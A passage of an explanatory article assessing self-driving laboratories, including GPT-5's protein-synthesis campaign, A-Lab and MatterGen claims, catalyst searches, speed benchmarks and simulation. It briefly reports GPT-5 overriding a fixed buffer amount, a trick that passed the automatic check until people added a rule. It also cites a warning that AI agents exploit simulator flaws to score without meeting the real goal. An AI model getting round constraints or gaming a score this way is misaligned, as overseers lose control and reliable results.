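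Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this is a known material. In 1971, chemists reported a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with the same structure but equal amounts of the two metals. That oxide was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and the training data contained three ordered versions of it. The 1971 report places the oxygen atoms at different coordinates, but rotating the crystal by 90° makes the two structures the same to within measurement error.

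Juelsholt also found a mistake in the analysis. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens their scattering, but the published refinement had set the vibration to zero. The program therefore fitted the weaker peaks by putting less tantalum, the heavier metal, on the shared sites. With realistic vibration, the crystal was 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, instead of one third and two thirds, and the sample contained 10% chromium oxide instead of 2%. Juelsholt cautions that the 43% figure may also be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument.

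The developers had acknowledged the problem of disorder in their own paper, and Juelsholt credits them for it. He did not contact them before publishing, so his article does not include their answer. Juelsholt claims in his subtitle that MatterGen predicts compounds from its training data, which goes a little too far, since nobody had reported the exact proportion of one to two. Still, it is difficult to see what was discovered, because that proportion lies within a range of mixtures that chemists already knew, and the known equal mixture is harder to compress (181 gigapascals, against 169 measured for the new sample).

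### Measurements that would have settled it

Both laboratories tested their predictions physically, but neither test answered the question that mattered. If an ordered crystal and a disordered one would give the same pattern, measuring that pattern cannot show which one the laboratory made, so the expected information gain is zero. The same is true of another growth test of the gene that Adam misjudged.

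Sometimes a scan that started at a lower angle would have been enough to tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one. For one A-Lab target, a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the ordered crystal should have an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. In other cases the peak was within range, and the software only had to compare its measured height with the heights predicted by the ordered and disordered models. For a magnesium manganese nickel oxide, one peak should be 59% as high as the strongest peak if the crystal is ordered and 33% if it is disordered. The measured peak was much lower than the model of the ordered target predicted, which is evidence against order.

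When two metals have nearly the same number of electrons, neutron diffraction can help tell them apart, because neutrons scatter from nuclei. Nickel has only one more electron than cobalt, but it scatters neutrons about four times as strongly. An earlier study used neutron diffraction on phosphates containing two such metals and found that the metals were partly ordered. Tin and antimony scatter neutrons with similar strength, so the compound that contains them would probably need a method that probes each atom's surroundings, such as nuclear magnetic resonance.

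The composition of a mixture has to be measured grain by grain. Measuring the metals in MatterGen's whole powder would not easily have settled whose reading of it was right, because the developers' reading implies about 2.1 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom and Juelsholt's about 1.8. Within a single grain of the main crystal, the ratios would be 2.0 and 1.3, which are easier to tell apart. An electron microscope that detects the X-rays each element gives off can measure the ratio in a single grain. The A-Lab team had used one on a failed target, a calcium chromium phosphate, and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom where the recipe called for 0.66, which showed that phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace. The same check on the successes would have shown, for example, whether calcium had entered the supposed calcium nickel phosphate, whose diffraction pattern is almost identical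 to that of pure nickel phosphate.

A single crystal gives clearer evidence than a powder because its reflections do not overlap, but growing one can take separate work for each compound. As an easier safeguard, the A-Lab could have run a control by making the known disordered compound on purpose, scanning it beside the new sample, and claiming a discovery only if the two differed.

These checks take time, and Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to do the analysis. Szymanski and colleagues now recommend adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future autonomous laboratories. Scientific American reported in mid-2026 that the A-Lab, where researchers could see only the starting ingredients and the final product, was installing a furnace system that tracks reactions as they happen. That should help the software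 learn which ingredients react and when. Determining whether two metals in the product are ordered will still require a measurement that can distinguish order from disorder.

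## What have self-driving laboratories achieved?

The A-Lab had to identify the powders it made. Most self-driving laboratories have an easier measurement, because they try to improve a number that an instrument can read, such as the yield of a reaction or the power of a fuel cell. Several have found mixtures or materials that score better than earlier ones, but it is harder to tell how much of each improvement came from the AI's choices.

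### Making protein with GPT-5

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells and growing the cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break bacteria open and keep the extract, which contains the protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, an energy source and salts. The method is quick but expensive, and changing the amount of one ingredient can alter the best amount of another.

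In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks published a search for a cheaper mixture for making a protein. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, designed the experiments and Ginkgo's robots in Boston ran them. The protein was an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much was made by its brightness.

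GPT-5 designed whole plates of 384 wells, each well holding 20 microlitres. A plate tested 78 mixtures with four replicates of each, beside controls and known amounts of the protein. A program checked each design and rejected any that called for ingredients or volumes the laboratory could not supply. The robots filled the plates, usually kept them at 30 °C for 20 hours, and returned the measurements. Over six rounds in six months, they ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. (OpenAI's announcement gives 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which apparently includes plates outside the six rounds.)

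| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no results or example mixtures |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | New DNA template and cell extract, a computer, the internet, more data, and the paper describing the best published mixture |
| 4 | 62 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

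GPT-5's cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the baseline, the best published mixture. It also yielded 27% more protein, at 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) describes the baseline, which came from another group.

### How much of the saving was GPT-5's?

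The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. For the baseline, that is $1,676 ÷ 2.4 = $698. GPT-5's cheapest mixture cost about $1,283 a litre, so the saving came partly from a lower cost per litre and partly from a higher yield.

Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and less DNA, which together made up over 90% of the baseline's cost. The baseline mixture was 30% extract and had 8.7 nanomoles of DNA per litre. The campaign's standard protocol set these at 25% and 5 nanomoles, and all six of the best mixtures have exactly those amounts, so people apparently chose the amounts. The published figures imply that the cost per litre fell by about $390, of which about $330 was extract and DNA. If the baseline mixture had kept its yield at the lower doses, it would have cost about $560 per gram, which is halfway from its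 original cost to $422.

The baseline mixture might not have kept its yield with less extract, in which case GPT-5 would deserve credit for finding ingredients that let the reaction work with less. Settling this would require making the baseline mixture at Ginkgo with the same extract and DNA at the same doses. Smith and colleagues instead took the baseline's cost and yield from Olsen and colleagues' paper. They used that paper's prices wherever it gave them, so price differences don't explain the result. But the two laboratories prepared their extracts separately, and yield also depends heavily on equipment. When Olsen and colleagues ran their own mixture in a 4-millilitre reactor with extra oxygen, it yielded 3.7 grams per litre, more than GPT-5's best mixture made in tubes.

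Cost and yield both improved sharply in round 3, but nearly everything else changed in that round too. A better DNA template or extract would probably raise the yield of many mixtures, whoever designed them. The paper on the baseline gave GPT-5 a good recipe to start from, and the computer let it analyse its data properly. Because these changes were made together, nobody can say how much each one contributed. Two controls would have helped a lot. The robots could have repeated some of the best round 2 mixtures with the new DNA and extract, and GPT-5 could have designed half of the 48 plates without seeing the paper.

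Even before it saw the paper, GPT-5 had suggested potassium phosphate, ribose and nucleoside monophosphates (cheap precursors of the building blocks of RNA), all of which are important in the baseline mixture. Some earlier published mixtures had also used these, so GPT-5 was choosing well from known options. Several of the more than 20 extra ingredients it proposed ended up in one or more of the best mixtures.

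The study had only one planner, GPT-5, so there is no way to know whether a Bayesian optimiser would have chosen better or worse mixtures. Smith and colleagues believe that work at this scale and speed would have been impossible without a laboratory driven by a language model, but the robots account for most of the scale, and a Bayesian optimiser could also have filled 480 plates. Olsen and colleagues reached their baseline by testing 1,231 mixtures in about 175 hours of laboratory work, using statistical designs, an active-learning program and their own expertise. They cut the cost of the reagents (everything except extract and DNA) by an average of 95% compared with earlier formulas. GPT-5 tested 24 times as many mixtures and cut the reagent cost by a further 57%, though it started from a mixture that was already cheap.

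### Tubes and small wells

The headline cost comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand, chosen to match the tubes the baseline group had used. The robots ran the search in 384-well plates, where much less oxygen reaches the liquid. The table gives yields in grams of protein per litre.

| Mixture | Tubes | 96-well plates | 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.39 | not tested | about 0.25 |
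| GPT-5's cheapest | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5's most consistent | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |

The cheapest mixture yielded less than a tenth as much protein in the small wells as in tubes, so a gram would cost about $4,400 there. The most consistent mixture would cost about $1,800 per gram in the wells and $430 in tubes, which is $8 more than the cheapest mixture costs in tubes. The most consistent mixture is therefore the better recipe for a robotic laboratory that works in small wells.

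However, its advantage in small wells is uncertain. The standard deviation across eight replicates was 0.38, more than half the average, and the baseline's figure of 0.25 is an estimate from another group's graph. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) is probably right that some of the new mixtures work better with little oxygen, since several of the six best made at least about twice as much protein as the baseline.

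### Spermidine

After the last round, Smith and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to summarise its findings. The summary included spermidine, a small molecule that binds to DNA and RNA, as a cheap way to raise the yield. In round 5, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre for mixtures with spermidine and 0.131 for those without.

But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures got spermidine. If it tended to add spermidine to recipes that were already promising, the same gap would appear even if spermidine did nothing. Incubation also varied between plates. Some spent up to 30 hours in the incubator when the laboratory was busy, and others had 6 hours with shaking, depending on which instrument was free.

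Other evidence makes a doubling from spermidine look unlikely. Neither the two cheapest mixtures nor the baseline contains it. Olsen and colleagues saw no improvement when they added spermidine on its own to a simple version of their mixture, though it might still help in combination with other ingredients. The same doubt applies to adenosine, which was associated with a similar doubling in round 5 (0.279 against 0.138) but appears in only one of the six best mixtures.

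Smith and colleagues call these conclusions plausible but say they need further experiments. The robots could easily test them by making several of the best mixtures with and without spermidine and putting each pair on the same plate.

### Noise, faulty plates and other proteins

Early in round 0, replicates of the same mixture varied by more than 40% (standard deviation as a share of the average). GPT-5's notes described this as a problem. People then diluted some ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The median variation fell to 17%, and 90% of plates were below 30%.

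With four replicates, a variation of 17% leaves an error of about 8.5% in each mixture's average. That is accurate enough to find promising regions but not to pick the best of thousands of mixtures. If 7,800 mixtures, about the number in round 5, were all equally good, the best average would be roughly 30% too high by chance. The team therefore retested the leading mixtures in tubes, so the $422 figure does not depend on a chance high result in one plate. The difference between the cheapest mixture at $422 and the next at $425 is not meaningful, because the error in each yield is much larger.

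Two of the 480 plates turned out to be faulty after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed amount of buffer to make room for more ingredients, and the wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres. Joy Jiao of OpenAI was probably describing this plate when she said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that the model had set the amount of water to a negative number. In the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

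Two in 480 is a low rate, but it covers only designs that passed the automatic check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. The check also missed the buffer trick until people added a rule against it.

People wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, bought the new ones that GPT-5 suggested, and improved the extract. This division of labour is usual in such laboratories, but it means that "autonomous" mainly describes choosing the mixtures and filling the plates.

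The team also tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins. Six appeared in visible amounts on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Olsen and colleagues had made more than 20 proteins with the baseline, including complete antibodies, and had tested it at three sites with separately prepared ingredients, so there is better evidence that the baseline works for other proteins and at other sites. Current or former employees of the two companies wrote the GPT-5 paper, and the companies funded it. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory developed the baseline, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". His praise is somewhat more credible because the result had just beaten his own record, but other researchers still need to repeat the experiment. They could do so fairly easily, since the mixture is now on sale.

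### Catalysts for carbon dioxide, fuel cells and hydrogen

The catalyst search that supposedly took 5 weeks instead of 60 aimed to use electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. In *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) chose 15 elements and allowed up to three in each catalyst. Robots first made each element alone and every pair in equal parts, for a total of 15 + 105 = 120 catalysts. Further rounds of 30 brought the total to 300.

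After each round, a model learned to predict which catalysts would pass a rising threshold for propylene. The model drew a separate curve for the effect of each feature, such as the presence of copper, and people could change a curve they thought was wrong. In the fourth round, the model correctly identified all ten good catalysts, with two false alarms. The best catalyst, found in the fifth round, was 98% copper and 2% indium.

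The catalyst produced propylene faster than any previously reported under comparable conditions. But only 2% of the current went into making propylene, and the test lasted 30 hours, while the researchers say practical use needs more than 500. The group made a batch 1,500 times larger by hand and confirmed the performance in a bigger cell. This is a good check on the robots' work, but not confirmation by another group.

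The time saved is uncertain too. The 60 weeks come from *The convergent laboratory*, whose co-author Edward Sargent helped lead the search. Kim and colleagues estimated that a conventional search testing 12 catalysts a week would have taken 34 weeks. They simulated that search on a model fitted to their own 300 results, so the estimate depends on how well the model describes catalysts that nobody made. They also report an acceleration of 165, which the Trienens Institute's *Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026) presents as 165 times faster. The 165 is a ratio of scores that also count human labour and the amount of data. It can't be a ratio of times, because 34 weeks divided by 165 is about a day and a half, and the robots needed 15 hours just to make the powders for one round.

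In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Zhang and colleagues at MIT described CRESt, a platform they used to search for a cheaper electrode catalyst for a fuel cell that runs on formate, a salt. According to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*, CRESt first used models to describe each possible recipe based on the scientific literature. It then narrowed the search to the directions that seemed to matter most and used Bayesian optimisation within them. In three months, CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries in 3,500 electrical tests.

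The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. That ratio somewhat overstates the improvement, because diluting an expensive metal with cheaper ones raises power per dollar even if the power stays the same. More impressively, a working fuel cell with the catalyst set a record for power density while using a quarter as much precious metal as earlier devices. All of these figures come from the group that built the platform.

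Poor reproducibility nearly undermined the search early on. Cameras and a vision-language model helped by spotting problems such as a sample whose shape was off by a millimetre. People still did most of the debugging, and Ju Li, one of the leaders, describes CRESt as an assistant to researchers rather than a replacement for them.

The most important newer result may be a set of catalysts for making hydrogen from water, which Sargent, Jason Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues reported in Nature Catalysis in 2026. In acid, the catalysts that release oxygen from water fastest tend to break down quickly. The Trienens Institute, which Sargent directs, reports that the team combined predictions of activity, durability and ease of synthesis with 379 experiments, and found seven ruthenium-based oxides that beat the previous best combinations of activity and durability. If other laboratories confirm this,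 it will matter more than a small improvement in activity or durability alone.

### Tuning a physics instrument

In physics, closed loops often adjust equipment instead of making samples. To align an X-ray instrument, for example, software moves mirrors or crystals, measures where the beam lands, and chooses the next setting. An experiment can take seconds because nobody has to mix or heat anything. The drifting X-ray instrument described earlier is an example from 2026.

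Such a campaign produces a good setting for one machine. The setting may be out of date within hours, so there is little point in a second laboratory confirming it, but another group can test whether the same software aligns its own instrument. Unlike a catalyst, the result is useful because it gives scientists more time with a working beam, and any discovery comes from the experiments they do with it.

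### Recipes and explanations

Nearly all these results are better recipes for reaching goals that people had set. Smith and colleagues are fairly open about this, and compare their work to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", or research that solves problems within an accepted framework. Such recipes can be very valuable. For example, a durable catalyst that needs little precious metal would be useful even if nobody understood how it worked.

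Self-driving laboratories rarely explain why a result works, largely because of how their experiments are scored. GPT-5's search rewarded a low cost per gram, so a mixture containing spermidine that did well counted as a success whether or not the spermidine helped. Testing the same mixture without spermidine would have used wells that could have gone to a new candidate. Adam's designers, by contrast, built it to test hypotheses.

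The carbon dioxide search did lead to an explanation, but people supplied most of it. In the results from the 300 robot-made catalysts, Kim and colleagues noticed that copper catalysts made propylene alongside ethylene and almost no propane, while the other metals that worked made propane too. They proposed that the two groups join carbon atoms by different routes. They then tested the chemical steps on copper by hand. Propylene formed faster from carbon dioxide than from carbon monoxide, which suggested that something produced before carbon monoxide takes part. Adding formate to test one of the two candidates made little difference, which pointed to the other.

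Robots have recently found unexpected behaviour in the Biginelli reaction, which is more than a century old and normally joins three ingredients into a ring-shaped molecule. *Chemical Robots Find Hidden Reactivity in a Century-Old Reaction* (Nandi, 2026) reports that robots mapping the reaction, together with chemical AI, revealed a previously unknown version that joins seven molecules, some of them identical. A system that scored only the yield of the usual product would have recorded the seven-part molecule as a bad result.

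## How much faster are they than ordinary research?

A laboratory can save time by needing fewer experiments to reach a goal, by finishing each experiment sooner, or by running many at once. A claim such as "5 weeks instead of 60" combines these savings. Most researchers who have measured the speed of self-driving laboratories have counted only the experiments needed.

### Counting experiments

Researchers usually compare a campaign with a reference strategy, such as random choice, using two ratios. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define them as

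AF = n_ref / n_AI

EF(n) = y_AI(n) / y_ref(n)

The acceleration factor, AF, is the number of experiments the reference strategy needs to reach a target (n_ref) divided by the number the algorithm needs (n_AI). The enhancement factor, EF, compares the best result, y, that each has found after the same number of experiments, n.

If an algorithm reaches a yield of 80% on its 20th experiment and random choice gets there on its 120th, the acceleration factor is 120 ÷ 20 = 6. If the best yield from random choice after 20 experiments is 58%, the enhancement factor at that point is 80 ÷ 58, or about 1.4.

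The acceleration factor depends heavily on the target. If the algorithm passed 58% on its 10th experiment, the factor for a target of 58% would be only 2. The factor is often higher for harder targets, because random choice needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of recipes, and 693 for one of the best 0.1%. The review by Adesiji and colleagues gives two factors for Gongora and colleagues' search for the toughest 3D-printed structure. The factor is 18 when the target is the best result from a regular grid of designs, and 56 when the target is the algorithm's own best result.

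The enhancement factor cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median result. If the best yield is 90%, the limit is 3 when the median is 30% and 1.2 when the median is 75%. In Gongora and colleagues' search, the factor was only 1.2. The algorithm needed far fewer tests than the grid, but someone content with a structure about a sixth less tough would have gained little from it.

### What the median hides

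Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which reported a direct benchmark. The acceleration factors they collected ran from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The factors tended to rise with the number of variables, probably because each extra variable multiplies the combinations that random choice has to cover. Among the 33 factors the review lists, however, the median rises from 2.5 for searches with up to three variables to 10 for those with four, then falls to 7.4 for those with five or more.

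The enhancement factor typically peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then fell as random choice caught up. Matching a colour involves three free variables, because water makes up the rest of the volume. The peak should therefore come after 30 to 60 experiments, and Livermore's campaigns of 48 mixtures fall within that range. The rule is a useful guide to campaign length, but in the review's simulations random error delayed the peak considerably when results changed sharply from one recipe to the next.

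The median of 6 comes only from laboratories that published a benchmark. None of the 33 factors is below 1, perhaps because a group whose algorithm performed worse than random choice has little reason to publish the result.

Most of the comparisons also involved no new experiments. Nineteen of the 33 factors come from replaying old data, where the algorithm picks a recipe and software looks up the result. Another seven come from computed models. Replays are cheap and the best answer is known, but the algorithm can choose only recipes that somebody has already made. The review classes the remaining seven as physical comparisons. Their median is 18, so replays do not seem to have inflated the overall figure. But there are only seven, and two of them are the 18 and the 56 from Gongora and colleagues.

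What the algorithm is compared with probably matters more. Nineteen of the factors compare an algorithm with random choice, six with an evenly spread set of experiments and six with another algorithm. Only two involve people. In one of those, a computed search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed 10, a factor of about 1.3. Few scientists choose experiments at random, so a factor of 6 over random choice is weak evidence of the gain over an expert.

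Random choice is still a common baseline. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), every algorithm beat it on average. The Livermore campaigns allow a harder comparison, with Bayesian optimisation. Against that baseline, Claude's acceleration factor was 2.1 on the first target and 1.5 on the second. It is undefined for the third, which the Bayesian optimiser never matched. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, warn that optimisation speed does not show which of two laboratories is better when they worked on different problems.

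### Fifty chemists against an optimiser

The most informative contest with people was an online game. *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) describes how 50 chemists and engineers tried to raise the yield of one step in making a drug candidate. The players came from the company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities, and ranged from graduate students to professors. They could vary the solvent, base, temperature, concentration and ligand (a molecule that binds to the palladium catalyst). Each player could run five experiments per game day for up to 20 days. The researchers had already run all 1,728 combinations in the laboratory, so the game returned real results.

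Over the first five experiments, the players' yields were 15% higher than those of the Bayesian optimiser, which began with random choices. By the 15th experiment the optimiser had overtaken them on average, and from about the 25th its lead was statistically significant. All 50 of its runs reached the best yield, while 28 of the 50 players came within 1% of it. The three best recipes all used an unconventional ligand, which the optimiser found quickly. Shields and colleagues suggest that chemists may have favoured ligands they knew from similar reactions.

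The rules favoured the optimiser in one respect, because players could not look anything up, whereas the team had tuned the optimiser's settings on six other palladium reactions. Many players also stopped early, often because they thought they had finished. Shields and colleagues calculated that the optimiser's lead would no longer have been significant if all of these players had found a perfect recipe in their next batch. That assumption is far too generous to the players, so the optimiser was probably better, but by less than the difference in raw averages.

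Starting the optimiser with the players' first choices gave it an early advantage that largely disappeared later in the campaign. A chemist's knowledge therefore seems most useful when the budget is around ten experiments. It may also matter more in larger searches. One referee, whose report appears in the *Peer Review File*, objected that running every reaction beforehand defeats the purpose of such an algorithm, and that real searches can involve millions of combinations. This does limit how far the result applies, but the complete set of results was needed to know how close each player came to the best yield.

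The game has not settled the question for language models either, since the Liverpool chemists later beat one in a real laboratory.

### Fewer runs, quicker runs and parallel runs

Even a large acceleration factor does not show how many days a laboratory saves. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job becomes faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the time that the improvement affects, k is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose heating, incubation and measurement take 70% of a project's time, and robots and software speed up only the other 30% (p = 0.3). Even if they make that 30% instantaneous, the project runs only 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times faster.

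Reducing the number of runs saves time in a different way because it also removes heating. In a hypothetical case, choosing experiments at random takes 96 runs to reach a goal and an algorithm takes 16. Each run requires 7 hours of heating and measurement and 3 hours of other work, and the equipment can heat and measure eight samples at once.

| Method | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 96 random runs, one at a time | 960 | 1 |
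| Other work becomes instantaneous | 672 | 1.4 |
| Eight samples heated and measured together | 372 | 2.6 |
| Algorithm cuts the runs to 16 | 160 | 6 |
| All three changes | 14 | 69 |

The last row is too optimistic. Sixteen runs in batches of eight make two rounds, so the algorithm could use earlier results to choose new experiments only once and would probably need more runs. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, a benchmark of 61 tasks involving proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, found that smaller batches recovered more of the best candidates for the same total number of experiments.

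At Livermore, choosing a mixture took seconds, while making and measuring it took about 4.5 minutes. An instant planner would therefore have shortened the campaigns by only 6 or 7%. A faster robot or a planner that needed fewer mixtures would have helped much more.

Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, warn that one slow step can cancel most of the benefit of a closed loop. Their group automated the making and testing of electrodes for converting carbon dioxide, and the whole workflow ran three times faster than by hand. They recommend replacing a slow measurement with a quicker one that correlates with it. This can save a lot of time, but the algorithm may then find recipes that do well only on the quick measurement.

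Gains are usually even smaller for a complete project, much of which takes place outside the loop. Scientific American reports that Roche credited AI with developing a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than conventional methods.

### The A-Lab's hundredfold speed

According to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023), the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person. The same page gives its output as 100 to 200 samples a day, which implies that a person processes about two. In the 17-day campaign, however, the A-Lab ran 353 experiments, or about 21 a day, which is roughly 10 times that person's rate.

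Scientific American later reported that the A-Lab "iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher". An iteration normally means trying a recipe, reading the result and choosing the next one. In the 2023 campaign each sample spent four hours at its full temperature, so the laboratory could have completed at most six rounds a day on one material, even if the other steps had taken no time. A chemist who heats a sample overnight and scans it in the morning completes one round a day. Unless the heating has become far shorter, the hundredfold figure must come from counting samples that the laboratory handles in parallel.

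Ceder told Berkeley Lab that "the important thing is not working in parallel, but instead to iterate rapidly". But only six of the campaign's 36 confirmed successes needed the active-learning algorithm.

Brown and colleagues credit ARES, a laboratory that grows carbon nanotubes, with up to 100 times the throughput of conventional experiments. That figure also counts experiments. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that the important measure is how much faster people learn, and that the field lacks clean benchmarks for this. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. Only 30% of the A-Lab's recipes produced their targets, and its corrected paper no longer claims that any of the compounds is new to science.

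Quick results may also usefully change what researchers ask, which none of these counts measures. Ceder says that people lose interest in a question when they wait three months for a result, and start to ask different questions when answers come rapidly.

### What they cost

Neither the acceleration factor nor the enhancement factor includes the cost of building the laboratory. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) puts specialised commercial systems at more than $1 million. A general-purpose robot can cost about $10,000, but it needs more programming and often runs fewer experiments. One liquid-handling machine with a published design costs $400 in parts, but its users have to assemble it themselves. Brown and colleagues point to simplified laboratories costing under $50,000 that groups can use as test beds.

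Renting can avoid the initial expense. Tobias and Wahab estimate that equipping a laboratory may cost $800,000, plus $80,000 a year for maintenance, while a cloud laboratory starts at around $50,000 a month. At those prices, renting costs more in total after about a year and a half, though the comparison leaves out the staff an owner has to employ. Emerald Cloud Lab, a provider, says that a customer who uses its full capacity can process 46,620 samples a year, compared with 8,880 in a traditional laboratory.

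Building a laboratory also takes people away from experiments. Yan Zeng and ten students and postdocs needed a little over a year to build most of the A-Lab. If all of them worked on it full time, that is about 11 person-years. At two samples each per working day, they could have made about 5,500 samples by hand instead. The A-Lab would need roughly nine months at its 2023 campaign rate to make as many, without counting the cost of the equipment or the work of the people who keep it running. Building such a laboratory is reasonable if it will run for years on many problems, but not for a single search.

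*AI and automation* lists maintenance, repairs and upgrades as costs that continue after the laboratory opens, and warns that the chemicals for large-scale or continuous experiments can be prohibitively expensive. An algorithm that needs fewer runs reduces spending on chemicals, but robots that run more samples a day increase it.

Some companies claim much larger savings. Lila Sciences told Scientific American that it had developed an experimental cancer treatment, which modifies immune cells inside the body, for about 1% of the cost of the leading effort. The company has published this claim as a case study, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

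## Can simulation replace the experiment?

Every robotic experiment uses up material and time. A simulation needs only computing time, and software can run thousands of simulations while a furnace heats one batch of samples. How much laboratory work simulation saves depends on the task, because picking out promising candidates takes far less accuracy than showing that one of them works.

### Screening and starting estimates

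Suppose 1,000 untried recipes have real yields that average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A poor simulation predicts each yield with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the recipe with the highest prediction will have a predicted yield of 86% and a real yield of 63%. The top prediction is too high because picking the highest of many noisy predictions favors recipes whose yields were overestimated. Even so, testing that one recipe would give a higher yield, on average, than testing ten recipes at random and keeping the best, which would average 55%.

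This works only if the errors are random. If the simulation overrates a whole family of recipes, such as those with a certain solvent, all the top candidates may come from that family. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters, not as like-for-like replacements for tests. They also warn that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score highly without meeting the real goal.

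Simulations can also give a closed loop a better starting point. In the earlier example of a reaction at different temperatures, the surrogate model predicted a yield of 40% at every temperature until the first result came in. A simulated yield curve can replace that initial prediction, and real results then correct the curve where it is wrong.

### A cheap source beside real tests

In multi-fidelity optimisation, the software chooses both the next recipe and whether to test it with a cheap, less accurate simulation or an expensive, accurate experiment. One surrogate model covers both and estimates from the data how closely the simulation matches the experiment.

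A common measure of that closeness is R², the share of the variation in real results that the simulation accounts for. If the model's uncertainty about a recipe's real yield is 10 points, a simulation with an R² of 0.98 cuts it to 10 × √(1 − 0.98), or 1.4 points. An R² of 0.8 leaves 4.5 points, and an R² of 0.49 leaves 7.1. Running the same simulation again does not reduce the uncertainty further, because it gives the same answer.

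In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) compared searches that used both an accurate source and a less accurate one with searches that used only the accurate source. They scored the difference as a discount, which is positive when using both sources did better.

| Search | Cost of cheap source (accurate source = 1) | R² | Largest discount |
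|---|---|---|---|
| Porous framework materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Solvation energy of molecules | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarisability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarisability, with a worse and dearer cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 or −1, depending on the acquisition function |

In the last row, the cheap source at best did not help, and with expected improvement it made the search much worse. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues advise using a cheap source only if it costs less than about a tenth of the real test and has an R² above 0.8. A laboratory starting on new chemistry has to estimate the R² from its first few recipes. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* also warns that a weak or strongly biased source can use up the budget without improving the search.

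A drug search on a real automated platform suggests that the R² rule is too strict for very cheap sources. *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* (McDonald, Koscher and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT team's search for molecules that block histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. The software could choose among three tests. Docking calculates how well a molecule fits the protein, and it tracks real potency only weakly. A single-dose laboratory test tracks potency better, and a full dose–response curve measures it directly. The team set the costs of these tests at 0.01, 0.2 and 1, with a weekly budget of 10, so one full curve cost as much as 100 dockings.

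The platform docked more than 3,500 molecules, made and screened more than 120, and picked a handful for people to make and measure by hand. It found several new inhibitors that work at concentrations below one micromolar and lack the chemical group that makes existing ones hard to use as drugs. Docking was probably useful despite its weak correlation because it took so little compute and the model could learn which kinds of molecule docking was reliable for.

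McDonald and colleagues also replayed published data on five other proteins, where the mixture of tests was not always the best method. For one protein, the cheap tests predicted the expensive one well, and the traditional funnel, which screens everything cheaply and retests the best, found the top molecules fastest. For another, the cheap tests barely predicted potency, and full curves alone worked best. The mixture helped most when the cheap tests predicted the expensive one moderately well, particularly when the candidate molecules were very varied.

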